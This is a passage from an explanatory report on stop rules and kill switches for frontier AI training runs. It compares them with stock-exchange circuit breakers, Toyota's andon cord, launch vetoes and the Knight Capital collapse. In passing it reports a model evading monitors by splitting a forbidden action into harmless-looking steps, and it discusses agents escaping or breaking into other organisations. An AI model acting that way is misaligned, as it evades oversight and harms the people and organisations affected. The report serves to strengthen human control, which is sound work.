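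OpenAI accepts that it can't yet make safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. Engineers can usually inspect a reactor's design before the reactor starts running. But a model changes during training, so its safety case has to cover abilities it doesn't have yet. A case approved on the first day could be badly out of date by the tenth, so a company would need to reopen it at fixed points during training as well as after incidents.

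### Stop rules in other industries

Stock exchanges use some of the clearest automatic stops. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index usually halts trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day. Rosenbacke and colleagues like these "circuit breakers" because exchanges choose the level while everyone is calm. But no number as visible as a share index measures how badly an agent is behaving. A short break can also give frightened traders enough time to reconsider, but it won't fix a hole in a company's security. And an exchange halts all its traders at once, so stopping doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to a rival.

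Circuit breakers can also backfire. China introduced one in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had twice ended trading early. Its regulator said some investors had hurried to sell before the halt, which pushed prices towards the trigger faster. An AI company could have a similar problem if teams rushed risky work through before a scheduled review.

At Toyota, even the most junior assembly line worker can pull a cord on seeing a problem, and nobody may punish them for it. The cord first calls a team leader, and the line stops if the two of them can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that worker's station. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works in much the same way, since the default is to stop unless somebody can clear the problem in time. But car workers pull the cord routinely and can usually see the defect. An engineer who halts a frontier training run may be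 doing it for the first time, because of a few odd lines in a log, and the stop may cost far more than a few minutes' production.

Before a rocket launch, the flight director asks each team whether it is ready, and one "no-go" is enough to hold the launch. OpenAI's proposed vetoes resemble this. But a poll only helps if the people who see the danger are part of it. In 1986, engineers at a contractor warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather, but they could only advise, and the shuttle broke apart. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of the policy, argues that a veto for the engineers would have prevented the launch. It suggests that four groups should each have to approve a risky deployment or further development past a checkpoint, and that each should have a "big red button" for emergencies. The button is needed because a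 model in training keeps acting for weeks after everyone has voted "go", whereas a rocket waiting on the pad is fairly safe.

The trading firm Knight Capital had no stop button ready on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that a technician had failed to copy new software to one of the firm's eight servers. When the market opened, old code on that server began sending large numbers of unintended orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, if staff had been allowed half an hour to investigate before they had to stop the system, the firm would have lost about $300 million by then.

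Knight also had a warning before trading began. Its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. The firm had no written procedure for a serious technical failure. Once the losses started, engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and they made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly.

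Knight's failure has much in common with OpenAI's in July, including ignored early signs and repairs that missed the cause. But Knight's program was simple, and its activity was not concealed. The firm could also count the losses by the minute and bore most of them itself, so it had a strong reason to act quickly. When an agent breaks into another organisation, the developer may see no loss until somebody complains.

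### When a stop should be automatic

The usual objection to automatic stops is that they cause false alarms. Suppose that pausing one of Tarn's training runs for four hours wastes $200,000 of computing time, and that a real escape would cost $20 million if nobody stopped it. A pause is then worth its cost whenever the chance of a real escape is above 1%. Even if 98 of every 100 alarms were false, Tarn would save money by pausing for all of them.

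That calculation treats each alarm separately. With 20 alarms a week, the run would be idle for 80 of 168 hours, and Tarn's managers would soon want less sensitive monitors. But if the run consists of 1,000 jobs of equal size, a four-hour stop of only the job that set off the alarm would waste $200. Automatic stops therefore make most sense for single actions and jobs, where a mistaken stop costs little and is easy to reverse. Software could extend the stop to the whole run if several jobs set off the same alarm, or if nobody decided in time.

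People still judge unfamiliar situations better than software does. OpenAI's long-running model split a forbidden action into steps that each looked harmless, and a fixed trigger may miss such behaviour. Staff should therefore be free to stop a system even when no alarm has sounded. Restarting should always require a person, who can check whether the cause of the stop has gone away. Stopping a product needs more care than stopping a research system, because customers may depend on it. If a hospital relied on an agent to order medicines, an abrupt stop could do more harm than an hour of close supervision.

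The freedom to stop a system does little good if staff are afraid to use it. An on-call engineer who halts a frontier training run may delay the work of hundreds of colleagues, some of them much more senior, and will look foolish if the alarm was false. A rule like OpenAI's helps because the engineer can point to it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the leaders of a training run are also responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account. That gives them a reason to back the engineer, unless the same reviews give more weight to finishing on time.

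Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep objectors' names out of the public record, but everyone inside the company will know who was on call. A written promise to treat any stop made in good faith as correct, even if the alarm proves false, would protect that person better. The board's safety committee could hear complaints of retaliation. People who fear blame for every missed incident may also stop systems far too often. Reviewing the reasons for a stop instead of its outcome would address both problems.

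Rosenbacke and colleagues also write that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". A company could test one fairly easily by running a harmless job that sets off a top-priority alert, without warning anyone on call, and having an outside evaluator time the detection, the decision and the stop. A drill like that before 20 September would probably have shown OpenAI that its automatic shutdown didn't work.
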